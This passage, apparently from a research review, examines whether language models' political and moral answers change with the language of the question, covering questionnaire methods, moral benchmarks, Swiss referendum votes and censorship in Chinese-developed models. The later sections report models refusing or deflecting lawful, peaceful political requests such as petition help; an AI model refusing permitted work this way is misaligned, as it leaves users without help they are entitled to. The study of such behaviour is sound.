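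The voting-advice statements are about policies on which European parties take positions, whereas many of the Political Compass statements are about personal morality and general attitudes. Weeber and colleagues also asked each question 30 times in each of several wordings and averaged the answers, which removes much of the effect of any one wording. Before comparing languages, they dropped nine of their 15 models for failing more than half of a set of robustness tests, such as whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes.

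This screening is sensible if the aim is to find out whether models have stable opinions that differ by language, because a model that changes its answer when someone swaps "agree" and "disagree" provides little evidence about that. But people use such models too, and their answers may vary most between languages. Weeber and colleagues' result covers fairly steady models, and it probably understates the differences that users of the other nine would see. Their overall comparison could also hide opposite differences on different issues. They did find significantly more support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

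The choice of questions may matter most. Lerner and Yvon report that Labat and colleagues varied the language and the wording together and found that the effect of language depended on the question. Two questionnaires with different questions could therefore give opposite results for the same model without either being wrong.

Didenko and colleagues got different results from two tests. In an earlier study of six models in five languages, they often found more variation between one model's answers in different languages than between different models in one language. For *GYROval* they wrote new questions based on another theory of values. Each question describes a situation and offers two reasonable options, for example one that defers to authority and one that favors personal choice. The score is the share of answers on one side, from 0 to 1. Between English and Russian, scores moved by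 about 0.03 on average and by 0.07 at most. Changing the model's role had a much bigger effect, with an average score of 0.80 when the models judged someone else's behavior and 0.57 when they acted on a user's behalf.

To compare the order of the models in the two languages, they used Kendall's *W*, which for two rankings is:

*W* = (1 + rank correlation) ÷ 2

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give 0.5 on average. The English and Russian rankings gave 0.909, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.82. The order was much more stable than on the Political Compass, but the test may make the models look more consistent than they are. Where the researchers could identify the option that counts toward the score, it came second 91.5% of the time, and they never swapped the order in the main experiment. A model that tends to pick the second option would score high in both languages,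 which would help it keep its rank.

### Training in one language

Similar answers in several languages could still be a coincidence, or the result of separate training in each language. Weeber and colleagues therefore tried to change two models' opinions using English alone. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from the English-language manifestos of political parties. They trained one copy of each model to prefer the left-wing answer to these statements and another to prefer the right-wing one. If a model's opinions are separate for each language, this training should change only its English answers.

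Its answers changed in all five languages, by nearly the same amount. The effect was stronger for the right-wing training because the models had started out on the left. A few gaps appeared in Llama 3.1, including a significant one on welfare. The short opinionated texts that the models wrote on several issues also generally changed in the expected direction.

This is good evidence that political opinions carry over between Western European languages, at least in two small models. It doesn't show that language makes no difference to the answers, because a model's opinions in French and English could shift together even if they were different to begin with.

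### What the tests cannot explain

Poor translation doesn't seem to explain all of the differences. The French shifts on the social scale persisted in both translations and in the paraphrase, and Mistral's votes on Swiss referenda were inconsistent across languages even though the government had written the text in every language. Gurgurov and colleagues also found more differences between languages in larger models, which generally read other languages better. That doesn't fit the idea that the models simply misunderstand the questions, although models that read a language better might also react more to small changes in meaning.

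The tests also can't easily explain a gap that appears only in questions about one country, such as the gap Waight and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's answers on China. A flaw in a test could affect only the questions about China, for instance if a term for the Communist Party sounds more positive in Chinese. But it is much harder to imagine a flaw that appears in country after country and grows as press freedom falls.

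If a model's answers depend on a question's wording, that is evidence that its positions are incoherent as well as that the tests are flawed. If rewording an English statement changes the answer as much as translating it into Spanish does, then language isn't a special problem, but the model has no stable position on that statement in English either. Users don't write in the fixed wording of a questionnaire, so they will run into the same instability.

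### What a convincing test needs

A tester needs at least two independent translations in each language, checked by native speakers who know its political vocabulary. Material that an institution has written in several languages is even better. Each question also needs several wordings in every language, including English, because a gap between languages has to exceed the variation within a language to count as an effect of language. GPT-3.5's economic shift of almost five points in French is larger than any effect of rewording that Levy Yeyati and colleagues report in English, but most of the economic shifts in Spanish do not exceed the largest of those effects.

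The tester should ask every question repeatedly at a temperature above zero, swap the order of the options, and include statements that point in opposite directions. Repeating questions is no substitute for asking many different ones. When Didenko and colleagues counted each of the roughly 3,200 responses per model and scale as separate evidence, 11 of their 22 comparisons between English and Russian were significant after correction for the number of tests. When they counted each scenario once, none were. Counting each scenario once is the right method for a claim about the model's values in general.

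A tester who makes a claim about one country needs to ask matching questions about other countries, and a tester who makes a claim about a model's politics needs to use a second questionnaire. The tester should also let the model answer some of the questions in its own words, because few users ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree".

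## Do the answers move toward the views of the people who speak the language?

When a difference between languages survives careful testing, researchers can check whether it is cultural adaptation by putting the same questions to the model and to the speakers, and comparing two numbers for each question:

model's shift = share of yes answers in Chinese − share of yes answers in English

speakers' gap = share of Chinese speakers who say yes − share of English speakers who say yes

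If a model adapts to the views of each language's speakers, its answers should shift most on the questions where the two groups differ most, and in the same direction as that difference. Across many questions, the correlation between the shift in its answers and the gap between the groups would then be clearly positive.

Researchers often measure something simpler, which is how close the model's answers are to the speakers' views in each language. Closeness can be a misleading sign of adaptation, as these invented figures show:

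| "Is it wrong to move a parent into a care home?" | Yes in Chinese (%) | Yes in English (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Model B | 45 | 45 | 0 |

Model A's rate of yes answers is 20 points too low in both languages, but the difference between its two rates exactly matches the difference between the two groups of speakers. Model B is 15 points off in each language, and its answers are the same in both. A test that measured only how close the answers are to the speakers' views would rank Model B higher.

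### Agreement with speakers of six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The smallest had 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the largest had 70 billion. The researchers used four sets of moral questions, which differ in whose judgments count as correct:

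| Question set | Content | Whose judgments | Translated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA | 148 cases in which someone breaks a rule | English-language participants | Yes |
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 items on common sense, duty, justice, welfare and character | English-language annotators | Yes |
| CMoralEval | 6,072 items from a Chinese moral test | Chinese annotators | Yes |
| UniMoral | 194 dilemmas per language | Speakers of each language | No |

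Each model's score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each possible answer, it combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. On questions with two options, guessing at random scores about 0.5 or a little more.

The two English sets can't show adaptation because English speakers' judgments count as correct in every language. A model that adapted to Hindi speakers' views would lose marks. As expected, the models scored highest on these sets in English.

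CMoralEval is a more useful test in principle, but the models scored about as well on it as random guessing would. A model that adapts to the language it is working in should match Chinese annotators best in Chinese. The 13 models averaged 0.46 in Chinese and a little over 0.5 in English and Russian, so their answers hardly reflected the annotators' judgments in any language, and the order of the languages means little.

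That leaves UniMoral, which Farid and colleagues included because its dilemmas and judgments come from speakers of each language. The average scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models agreed with English speakers far more than with speakers of the other languages, which suggests that they don't adapt equally well to every community. The gap can't be explained by translation or by scoring every language against one community's answers.

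A model that gave an English speaker's answers in every language could produce this pattern. It would match English speakers best, and the more another group disagreed with them, the less well it would match that group. The dilemmas may also have been harder in some languages than in others, since the researchers say they were collected independently in each one.

Weak language ability would produce the pattern too. The models have seen much more English than Hindi, and a model that misreads a dilemma will often disagree with people who understood it. The scores of individual models suggest that this explains a good deal of the gap:

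| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

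A score of 0.13 is too low to be explained by a cultural difference. A model that understood the Hindi dilemmas and judged them like an American would still agree with Hindi speakers on many of them, and random guessing would score about 0.5. A model can score 0.13 only by choosing the less popular option almost every time or by giving answers that the researchers' software couldn't read. The models had to reply in a strict computer-readable format, and in one example from the English sets, the Hindi reply contained no usable verdict.

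Of the two Qwen models, the one with 9 billion parameters scored 0.24 in Arabic and the one with 27 billion scored 0.90. Both faced the same dilemmas and were compared with the same speakers' judgments, so the difference must come from how well they handled the task in Arabic. Larger models don't always score higher, though. The smallest Gemma model scored 0.67 in Arabic, while the largest scored 0.13. The largest model's low score looks more like trouble with the answer format than a poorer grasp of the language.

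Llama 3.3 70B is the most interesting case for the adaptation view because it agreed with all six groups about equally well. Its scores span 9 points, no more than chance would produce with 194 dilemmas per language. It may have adapted to each group, or the groups may mostly agree on these dilemmas, so one set of answers matches all their views. To find out, one would have to compare its English answers to the Hindi dilemmas with the Hindi speakers' judgments. If the English answers match those judgments as well as its Hindi answers do, the model hasn't adapted.

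### Similar reasons behind different verdicts

If a model adapts to its users' culture, its reasons should change along with its verdicts. Farid and colleagues had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate how far the explanations of another, Qwen 3.5 27B, drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, had the largest share in five of the six languages, at 38% to 56%. In Hindi, the largest share was 38% for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules.

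Qwen also followed much the same steps in every language, usually identifying the problem and then applying an ethical principle to it. Its Chinese explanations showed no special concern with harmony or the group, and appeals to God's commands made up at most 3% in any language, including Arabic. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is similar across languages even when its verdicts differ, which is nearly the opposite of what adaptation predicts.

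They note that the stress on duty in Hindi broadly fits earlier research on South Asian ethics. Qwen's reasoning looked most adapted in Hindi, but its verdicts scored only 0.34 against Hindi speakers' own judgments, its lowest score in any of the six languages.

Some of the convergence probably comes from the instructions. For the part of ETHICS about welfare, the prompt told the model it was an expert in utilitarianism and should choose whatever was best for overall welfare. Other prompts asked for duty-based or character-based reasoning. The model got equivalent instructions in all six languages, which would make its reasoning look similar across languages even if it would have differed without them. The analysis also covers only one model, and a human expert checked only 40 of the ratings, in English and Hindi.

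The UniMoral data include the moral values of the people who judged the dilemmas. Farid and colleagues looked for links between these values and the models' choices, and found no significant ones in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. In English, the models' choices were associated with weaker concern for fairness among the speakers, and in Spanish with stronger concern. This doesn't look like adaptation to the speakers' values, though with 194 dilemmas per language the analysis could have missed weak links.

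They also searched OLMo 2's published training text for passages that matched the model's answers. Only about 3% of the words in an answer matched any passage. About 89% of the web pages that matched Chinese answers were in Chinese, but the most frequent matches included an essay-writing service's page on the self-interest of executives and an article about the design of a restaurant. These matches probably reflect stock phrases, and they are weak evidence of where the model's moral judgments come from.

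### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

Li and colleagues also found that verdicts change more than values do. They tested models on English and Chinese dilemmas, with the reasoning for each done in both languages. They took 847 of the dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and adapted the other 1,048 from CMoralEval.

On both sets of dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share of condemning verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average, twice as much as changing the dilemma's language did, even though one set came from a mostly English-speaking forum and the other from China. The ratio was similar when the researchers translated the dilemmas with Google Translate instead of language models. But the effects varied widely between models. Changing the reasoning language moved Baidu's ERNIE by more than 20 points,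 while each change moved Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 3.

The story's language affected individual verdicts at least as much as the reasoning language did, but the relative effect of the two depended on the dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, translating the story flipped clearly more verdicts than changing the reasoning language did for four of the nine models. Two of those four, Claude and Grok, had shown no such imbalance on the Reddit dilemmas.

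The direction of the change fits poorly with the adaptation view. The models generally condemned people less often when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. They were already more lenient than the human judges, condemning in only about 30% of the Chinese dilemmas, whereas 50% of the human judgments were condemning. Becoming more lenient in Chinese therefore moved them further from the Chinese annotators.

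This comparison is rough. The 50% figure comes from how the researchers converted the annotators' multiple-choice answers into verdicts, so it doesn't measure how harshly people in China judge one another. A model could also condemn less often and still agree with the annotators on more individual cases.

Li and colleagues then asked whether the models' priorities changed with the language. They had five language models rate how strongly each story involved care, equality, proportionality (getting what one deserves), loyalty, family authority, social authority and purity. From these ratings, they estimated how much each concern affected a model's verdicts. The ranking of the concerns hardly changed between languages (the average rank correlation was 0.88).

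The models' general readiness to condemn changed with the language, but their ranking of moral concerns stayed largely the same. There were exceptions, such as the paternity-test story, where equality was the leading concern in English and loyalty was in Chinese. Defenders of adaptation have this kind of change in mind, but the stable rankings suggest that it isn't typical.

The models may have been more lenient in Chinese simply because they reasoned less about the dilemmas. Their reasoning in Chinese was only about a quarter as long as in English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts.

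One result gives adaptation some support. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect of the language shrank but didn't disappear. Part of the effect may therefore come from the moral standards a model associates with Chinese. The experiment covered only English and Chinese, so it can't show whether the models would be just as lenient in Hindi or Arabic. If they were, the leniency would look more like a foreign-language effect than an adaptation to China.

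### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail, allows much larger comparisons with human judgments. It collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 460 scenarios of this kind, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and several versions of Llama. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

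For each model and language, the researchers measured six preferences: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over those of low status. They combined these into one distance from human opinion:

distance = √(sum of the six squared differences between the model's share and the human share)

The shares run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible distance is √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, had an overall distance below 0.6, which is equivalent to being about 24 percentage points off on each of the six preferences. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest from human opinion.

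This measure penalizes a model for being firm as well as for disagreeing with people. Suppose that 70% of people would save the younger person. A model that always saves the younger person sides with the majority but is 30 points off, while a model that chooses at random is only 20 points off. GPT-4o Mini gave nearly all its answers in one direction on most of the preferences, which accounts for much of its distance. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which tends to make any model look firmer.

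The models' preferences varied considerably between languages. In one example, a model asked in German or Swahili would save a boy over an elderly man, but in Chinese it would save the elderly man because he had more experience and contributed more to society. The Chinese answer may seem to reflect Chinese respect for age.

The broader pattern is harder to explain by culture. Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the preferences of Llama 3.1 70B, the model that came closest to human opinion, and the groups don't correspond to any obvious cultural regions. English fell into the same group as Finnish and Chinese. Georgian fell into a group with Filipino and Maltese, in which the model gave more weight to the lives of animals.

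Some of this variation probably comes from wording. The researchers tested five wordings of the prompt on two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five produced the same choice in 75.9% of cases, so in about a quarter of cases the choice depended heavily on the wording, even within one language.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether models were closer to human opinion in more widely spoken languages. For most models, they found no significant relationship. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from human opinion was 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. These results seem to conflict with the strong advantage of English on UniMoral.

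The conflict may not be real, because a language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a model knows it. Hindi, for example, has hundreds of millions of speakers but relatively little text online. A model that knows a language poorly could even look closer to people on this measure, since confused answers tend toward the middle and such answers score well.

The study also doesn't directly test whether the model adapts to the speakers of each language, because it only measures how close the answers in each language are to human opinion. Llama's smaller distance in Chinese could mean that it moved toward Chinese speakers' views, or that those views were already closer to its usual answers. The Moral Machine data are also organized by country, so Jin and colleagues had to match countries to languages by the number of speakers. This method can't separate the views of Spanish speakers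 in Mexico from those in Spain, for example.

### The German–French divide in Swiss votes

In Switzerland, researchers can directly compare the shift in a model's answers between German and French with the gap between the views of people who speak those languages. German- and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union. The Swiss call this divide the *Röstigraben* ("rösti ditch").

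Barmettler tested whether models reproduce the voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, using the models' votes on the 48 Swiss referenda. He measured the gap for each referendum by comparing the yes votes in German-speaking and French-speaking cantons (the Swiss equivalent of states), leaving out the bilingual ones. He then correlated this gap with the difference between the models' German and French answers. If the models adapted to Swiss voters, the correlation would be positive. It was −0.231, not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.114).

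With only 48 referenda, the test had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. It would have detected a true correlation of 0.3 only about 55% of the time, so failing to find a match is weak evidence that there isn't one. The evidence is a little stronger because the measured correlation was negative. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.49 to 0.07, which makes a strong positive correlation unlikely.

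But a real tendency could still be hard to see, because most of the models changed so little between German and French:

| Model | Same vote in every language (%) | Yes in German (%) | Yes in French (%) | Yes in Italian (%) | Yes in Romansh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3 | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 |
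| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 77.1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 |

GPT-5.4 changed only one vote between German and French, so there was almost no difference to compare with the gap between German-speaking and French-speaking voters. A model this consistent across languages isn't adapting its votes to either group. Barmettler left the title and date of each referendum in German in all four versions of the prompt, which may also have reduced the differences.

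Only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant differences between languages, and their largest shifts don't match a recognizable political position. In Italian, Llama voted yes on 94% of the referenda, which included both progressive and conservative proposals, so it must have supported nearly all of each kind. A voter with views typical of Italian-speaking Switzerland would have to reject some of them. Barmettler attributes shifts like this to the way the models process each language, which is plausible, although the lack of correlation can't prove it.

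Mistral's 82% in Romansh is less reliable because its many refusals in that language left only about 28 answers. Counting every refusal as a no would lower the share to about 48%, which is still far above the 17% in German, so the refusals alone don't account for the shift.

The refusals don't follow any clear cultural pattern either. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the German questions when it saw only a short summary, but just 13% when it saw the full official text. Grok rarely refused with the short summary, but with longer texts it refused 50% to 73% of the questions in French and 22% to 27% in German. These changes look more like quirks of the models' refusal training than a response to what French or German speakers want.

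GPT-5.4's consistency should also be treated with some caution. It matched the national result on 47 of the 48 referenda, and it may have memorized some of those results from its training text. A model that has memorized the national result will tend to give it in every language, even if it would have followed each community's views on an unfamiliar proposal. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the results of referenda held after a model's release. But he gives figures for only two models, Command A and Llama, with only eight such referenda each.

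The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, so outside reviewers may not have checked it. It also covers only Switzerland, where the language communities share a government and vote on the same proposals. A model might distinguish Chinese speakers from English speakers more easily than French-speaking Swiss from German-speaking Swiss.

### How much support adaptation has

The evidence supports only a limited form of the adaptation view. In the experiments by Lu, Song and Zhang, switching to Chinese moved some habits of thought in the direction psychologists would expect. But comparisons with people's moral judgments and votes do not clearly show that models' answers move toward the views of a language's speakers, and in Li and colleagues' Chinese dilemmas they seem to move away. It is too early to say that a model's answers in Hindi or Arabic represent the views of the people who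 use those languages.

Adaptation can't yet be ruled out either. The low Hindi scores in Farid and colleagues' study may reflect a model's difficulty with the language or the answer format rather than a lack of information about Hindi speakers' values. The Swiss test could have missed a modest effect, and the Moral Machine results come from older models.

A better test would give the same dilemmas to a model in Hindi and English, and to speakers of each language. If the model adapts, its Hindi answers should match Hindi speakers' judgments better than its English answers do, and the reverse should hold for English speakers.

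If the model's answers in Hindi don't match the views of Hindi speakers, a third version of each dilemma would help explain why. This version would be in English but state that the user lives in India and speaks Hindi. If the answers matched Hindi speakers' views only in this version, the model would have learned something about those views but failed to use it when the user wrote in Hindi. If the answers didn't match in this version either, the model would lack that knowledge or fail to apply it, and better Hindi alone probably wouldn't fix the problem.

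## In Chinese-developed models, how much depends on the language and how much on the developer?

American models are more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English, probably because of the text they learned from. A Chinese-developed model learns from much of the same text, but its developer must also follow Chinese rules on what the model may produce. If DeepSeek evades a question about a dissident in Chinese, either the text or the rules could be the cause. Asking the same question in English helps to separate the two, because it changes the language but not the developer. In most of the tests, changing the developer matters more than changing the language. How much the language matters depends on the model and on what the researchers count as a restricted answer.

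### What the rules require

In the summer of 2023, the Chinese government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15. According to Pan and Xu, the main duties are in Article 4, which requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Not all of the bans are political. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) note that the rules also cover discrimination, terrorism, obscenity and false information.

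Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services did so. Companies must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal output by screening it and retraining the model. Article 21 sets penalties under China's existing cybersecurity and data laws.

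The government leaves most of the enforcement to the companies, as it does with social media. The Cyberspace Administration of China monitors them and can fine them or shut them down. A ban on harming the nation's image is vague, so each company must decide what it covers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a company in this position will tend to restrict too much, because it risks a penalty for a forbidden answer but not for an unnecessary refusal.

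According to the regulator's account of a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. Pan and Xu also cite a Carnegie Endowment report that officials audit models for a high rate of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. A model could presumably pass such an audit by repeating the official position as well as by refusing to answer.

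### Where a restriction can act

A developer can restrict a model by choosing its training data, for instance by leaving out websites that criticize the government. It can also use post-training to teach the model to decline certain questions or give the official answer. Finally, it can add a filter to the finished model, which is a separate program that checks the user's question or the model's answer and can block it.

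The effects of training data and post-training are in the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them gets those effects too. A filter is part of the company's own app or online service, so the same model may answer differently there than on someone else's computer.

Filters sometimes leave visible signs. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, tested three Chinese chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI* and asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as the chatbot began to write the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Peace Prize in 2010. The model was evidently about to name him, so something other than the model must have deleted the text. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked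 Alibaba's Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country and got an error message, which also suggests a filter.

Noels and colleagues use such signs to sort refusals, attributing error messages and word-for-word identical refusals to filters, and refusals whose wording varies to the model's training. By this test, most of Qwen's refusals came from training. Ko also cites Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek's R1 model avoided political topics in several languages, as did models trained to imitate it. A filter on DeepSeek's website couldn't easily cause this avoidance.

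Censored training text should have most of its effect in Chinese. A filter that looks for Chinese words would miss the same topic in English, but one that recognizes meaning could work in any language. The effects of post-training largely carry over between languages. A restriction that is equally strong in English and Chinese is therefore more likely to come from post-training or a filter that recognizes meaning than from the training text.

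### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions on Chinese politics from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They tested four Chinese models, three of OpenAI's GPT models, and two versions of Llama 2, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations. Most of the models date from 2023, but Pan and Xu tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. The table gives the results in Chinese.

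| Model | Refused (%) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 36 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32 | between 8 and 22 |
| ChatGLM | 10 | 8 |
| The five other models | 0 to 3 | 6 to 10 (GPT models only) |

An answer was completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. The second answer looks like censorship, but the first could be an ordinary hallucination by a model with little information about Liu. The two groups of models also overlap on this measure, so the refusals are clearer evidence of a difference between them.

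All the models tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English. The five non-Chinese models refused at most 2.8% of the questions in Chinese, so their refusal rates in the two languages differed by less than 3 points. BaiChuan's refusal rate in Chinese was 57 points above the highest rate among those five, and ChatGLM's was 7 points above it. Pan and Xu report that the language gap within each Chinese model was also much smaller than the gap between the Chinese models and the others.

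They conclude that differences in training text can't explain the whole gap between developers. If Chinese text made the models refuse, switching to English should have removed most of the refusals. This is a good argument, but it isn't conclusive. Qwen 3, at least, seems to have learned from far more Chinese text than American models do, and such a model might carry some of that text's effects into English.

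Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese models refuse more often simply because they are more cautious, less capable or designed for different customers. They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that a censored Chinese search engine covers. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap between the two groups of models was much smaller. General caution or weak ability should have affected these questions too. The check is less useful for ruling out training text as the cause, since censors mostly remove text about the sensitive topics.

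The release dates are also consistent with regulation having increased refusals. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But it also came from a university project, which may have been less cautious than a large company, and one early model isn't enough to tell what the rules changed.

Pan and Xu think regulation "may be an important factor" in the refusals, and the evidence supports that wording. They don't claim to have proved that the rules cause the refusals. Models from different countries also differ in their training text, engineers, budgets and customers, and no one can assign these at random.

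Their way of counting refusals may also understate the language gap. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so a long, polite answer that avoided the question would not count. If models give more of these answers in Chinese than in English, the gap is larger than the difference in refusal rates.

### Open refusals and partial help

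Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen asking for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on one of 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage. Half asked for help organizing other people, for example to sign a petition, and half asked for help writing an opinion piece as an individual. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy or invented cities, changing only the names of the places and the government.

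They first gave the requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash):

| Share refused, in English (%) | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

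Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. All the requests in the table were in English, so the prompt language can't explain the difference. The developer matters most when the subject is China, where the two groups are 63 points apart. The American models also refused more often when asked about China, much as the Oversight Board found with protest flyers.

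The Chinese models refused 60% of the requests to organize people and 33% of the requests to write an opinion piece. Even when the aim was to support the government, they refused 54% of the requests to organize people. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned with posts that could bring people together than with criticism. General caution would do little to explain why a model would refuse to help with a petition for a minimum wage in Guangzhou but help with one in Lyon.

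The companies face the same rules but evidently apply them differently. Doubao refused requests to organize people far more often than requests for opinion pieces, while DeepSeek refused both about equally often. Doubao also refused 61% of the requests about foreign democracies, compared with 11% to 13% for the other three.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Asking for help to organize people raised the refusal rate by about as much as in English. But the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies fell from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese. Judging by refusals alone, the models seem to treat China as a special case much less when they answer in Chinese.

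Part of the reason is that they also deflect, avoiding the help that the user wanted without openly declining. Deflections made up 23.0% of the answers to political requests in Chinese, but only 2.2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections along with refusals, the gap in Chinese rose from 18 points to 32, while the gap in English stayed the same.

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests in English and helps with the other 40. In Chinese, it refuses 40, deflects 20 and helps with 40. Someone who counts only refusals will report that the model is more open in Chinese, though it helps with the same number of requests in both languages.

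"Deflection" here covers fairly mild cases. The raters counted an answer as a refusal if it only sent the user to official channels. The 23% counted as deflections gave at least some help, along with qualifications or redirections, and some may have been useful to the person asking.

Even with deflections included, the gap in Chinese is only about half the gap in English. The models may refuse fewer requests about China in Chinese, or they may refuse more requests about other countries, but we can't tell which from the size of the gap. The Chinese ratings are also preliminary, because Liu and colleagues hadn't yet resolved disagreements between the two AI models that rated the answers. Resolving them in English raised the gap only from 59 points to 62, so a similar correction in Chinese wouldn't change the comparison much.

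The developer's country mattered much less when Liu and colleagues asked models for help with abuses of power, such as manipulating an election or persecuting an ethnic group. On 58 of these requests in English, the Chinese models refused 89% and the American ones 65%. The American average was lower mainly because Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 21%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90% and 88%, about as many as the Chinese models. Developers in both countries have reasons to refuse requests that are harmful in themselves.

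### Questions about Taiwan

In February 2026, Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in traditional Chinese and in English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, avoided phrases Beijing uses for its claim to the island, and didn't evade the question.

This is a partisan standard, since an answer that calls Taiwan's status disputed and stops there could fail. The pass rate therefore measures how far a model agrees with one side, not how accurate it is. But Ko applied the same standard to every model in both languages, so the results can still show whether the developer or the language makes more difference. Adding up the published scores gives:

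| Answers that passed | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models | 15 of 60 (25%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Eleven American and French models | 85 of 110 (77%) | 91 of 110 (83%) |

The developer's country makes a difference of more than 50 points in either language, compared with less than 10 points for the language in either group. The groups overlap, though. Mistral Large 3, from France, passed on four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which passed on five in Chinese and six in English.

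Ko instead stresses that DeepSeek Chat passed on five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and that two other Chinese models passed on one more question in Chinese than in English. Ko suggests that Chinese companies may deliberately train their models to spread Beijing's position to English speakers, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

The evidence for a language gap is very weak. Ko reports a statistically significant gap only for DeepSeek Chat (*p* = 0.046), using an approximation that is unreliable with so few questions. The model's results differed between languages on four questions, and all four differences favored Chinese. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so the exact *p* is 0.125. The other two models' gaps are one question each, and MiniMax did better in English.

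A simpler explanation is that Ko wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese text. Ko recognizes that simplified characters might have produced lower scores in Chinese. Ko also says that 15 of the 17 models showed some difference between languages, but the published scores differ for only 12.
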